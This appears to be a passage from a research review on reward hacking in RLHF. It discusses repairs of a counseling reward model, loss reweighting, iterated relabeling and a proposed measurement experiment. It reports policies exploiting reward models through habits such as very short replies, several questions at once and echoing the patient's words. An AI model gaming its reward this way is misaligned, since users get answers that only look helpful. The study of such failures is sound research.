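Baldo and colleagues tried to use the list of discovered flaws to repair their counseling reward model. They paired responses that triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model with responses to the same prompts that triggered at least one penalty. This gave about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 or so. Test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on the new reward model also hacked it, with the same rise and fall on MindEval.

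Baldo and colleagues describe the 15 exploits in this run as mostly different from the earlier ones, but at least five closely match old ones, including asking several questions at once and repeating the patient's words back. The psychologists' original comparisons may still have favored these habits, and the new pairs may have only partly offset that preference. One new exploit was giving replies as short as "Night." Perhaps the pairs that penalized padding led the reward model to score short replies too highly.

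This is good evidence against relying on a single repair. It is weaker evidence about new human labels, because no psychologist compared the new policy's replies. The new pairs came from the penalties and the old reward model's scores.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

If the problem is a mismatch between the comparisons and the current policy, a developer could try to correct it without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the fact that a reward model can't match human judgment everywhere. The model fits best on the kinds of response common in its data, which came from the starting policy. As the policy changes, it would be better to trade some of that accuracy for accuracy on the responses the policy now produces, and more comparisons from the starting policy won't achieve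 this.

Their method retrains the reward model on the same labels but multiplies each comparison's loss by

weight = [π_now(chosen) · π_now(rejected)] / [π_start(chosen) · π_start(rejected)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write both responses in a comparison, that comparison counts nine times. With enough comparisons and a limit on the weights, the reward model's loss approaches the lowest it could achieve on the current policy's responses. The proof assumes that the starting policy gives every possible response some probability, as language models do. But a response that the starting policy writes once in a million tries is probably missing from the data, and reweighting can't add it. Reweighting also can't correct wrong labels. It might help with exaggerated traits, by giving more weight to the most extreme examples that annotators compared.

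On TL;DR summarization with Pythia 1B, the gold model rated the policy's summaries above the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, the figures were 89.6% and 80.5%. On a chat task with the same Qwen model, the gain was smaller, from 66.1% to 69.5%.

Reweighting may explain little of this. The raw weights vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. Each time they retrained the reward model, they also moved the KL penalty's reference to the current policy. In a single-run test, moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. Win rates varied by two or three points between random seeds, so the 1.1-point gain from adding one retraining could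 easily be chance. The later experiments with reference resets also improved policies without changing the reward model.

### New labels from the current policy

Collecting new comparisons can add responses that are missing from the existing data, which reweighting can't do. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labeling and training. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7B gold model labeled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy on the labeled pairs and a policy against that proxy.

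In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at those distances. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because there was more data. But proxies trained on only the newest comparisons, with no more data than in the first round, also kept the gold score from collapsing, so it matters that the labels cover the current policy's responses.

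Gains faded after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Each new policy can still produce responses unlike those in the latest comparisons. Restarting the policy from its initial version in every round was the most reliable approach, because a policy that had already overoptimized was hard to correct.

Wolf and colleagues used the same gold model to label the comparisons and to judge the result, so the labels had no errors by that standard. Repeated labeling still didn't eliminate hacking. If annotators consistently rewarded flattery, they would also repeat that mistake in every round of labeling.

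Newer systems update the reward model continuously. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and the policy as new choices arrive. A simulator makes the choices in its experiments. It reports that earlier online methods deteriorated badly after a number of batches, so fresh data alone don't guarantee stability. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses no new labels. It divides the current policy's responses into good and bad examples using the reward model's own scores, then trains the reward model on them. This keeps the reward model up to date with the policy's writing, but a high-scoring exploit would probably count as a good example.

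### How to measure the off-support share

None of these experiments measures how much reward hacking involves unsupported responses. The nearest figures come from Dai and colleagues, whose reward model disagreed with a stronger one on 24% of supported responses and 42% of unsupported ones. If half of a policy's responses were unsupported, they would account for almost two-thirds of the disagreements. Lowering their disagreement rate to 24% would, in that case, remove only 27% of all disagreements.

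Counting errors also ignores which ones the policy exploits. A better test would start with a policy that has already hacked its reward model, and spend equal amounts of labeling effort in three ways:

- The original annotators compare the policy's responses that are far from the training comparisons.
- The same annotators compare its responses that are close to them.
- Experts with time to check each answer relabel some of the original comparisons.

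Researchers would add each set of labels to a separate copy of the training data, retrain the reward model on each copy, and train a new policy against each retrained model. Other experts would then judge the policies at the same KL distance. If hacking mostly happens outside the training data, the first set should help much more than the second. If the third helps most, the labels were the problem. The researchers should measure how far responses are from the reward model's own comparisons, and do so in more than one representation, since InfoRM and an ordinary reward model disagree about which responses are outliers. The experts should also read many responses from each policy together, because they can't spot a habit like using "Okay" from a single pair.
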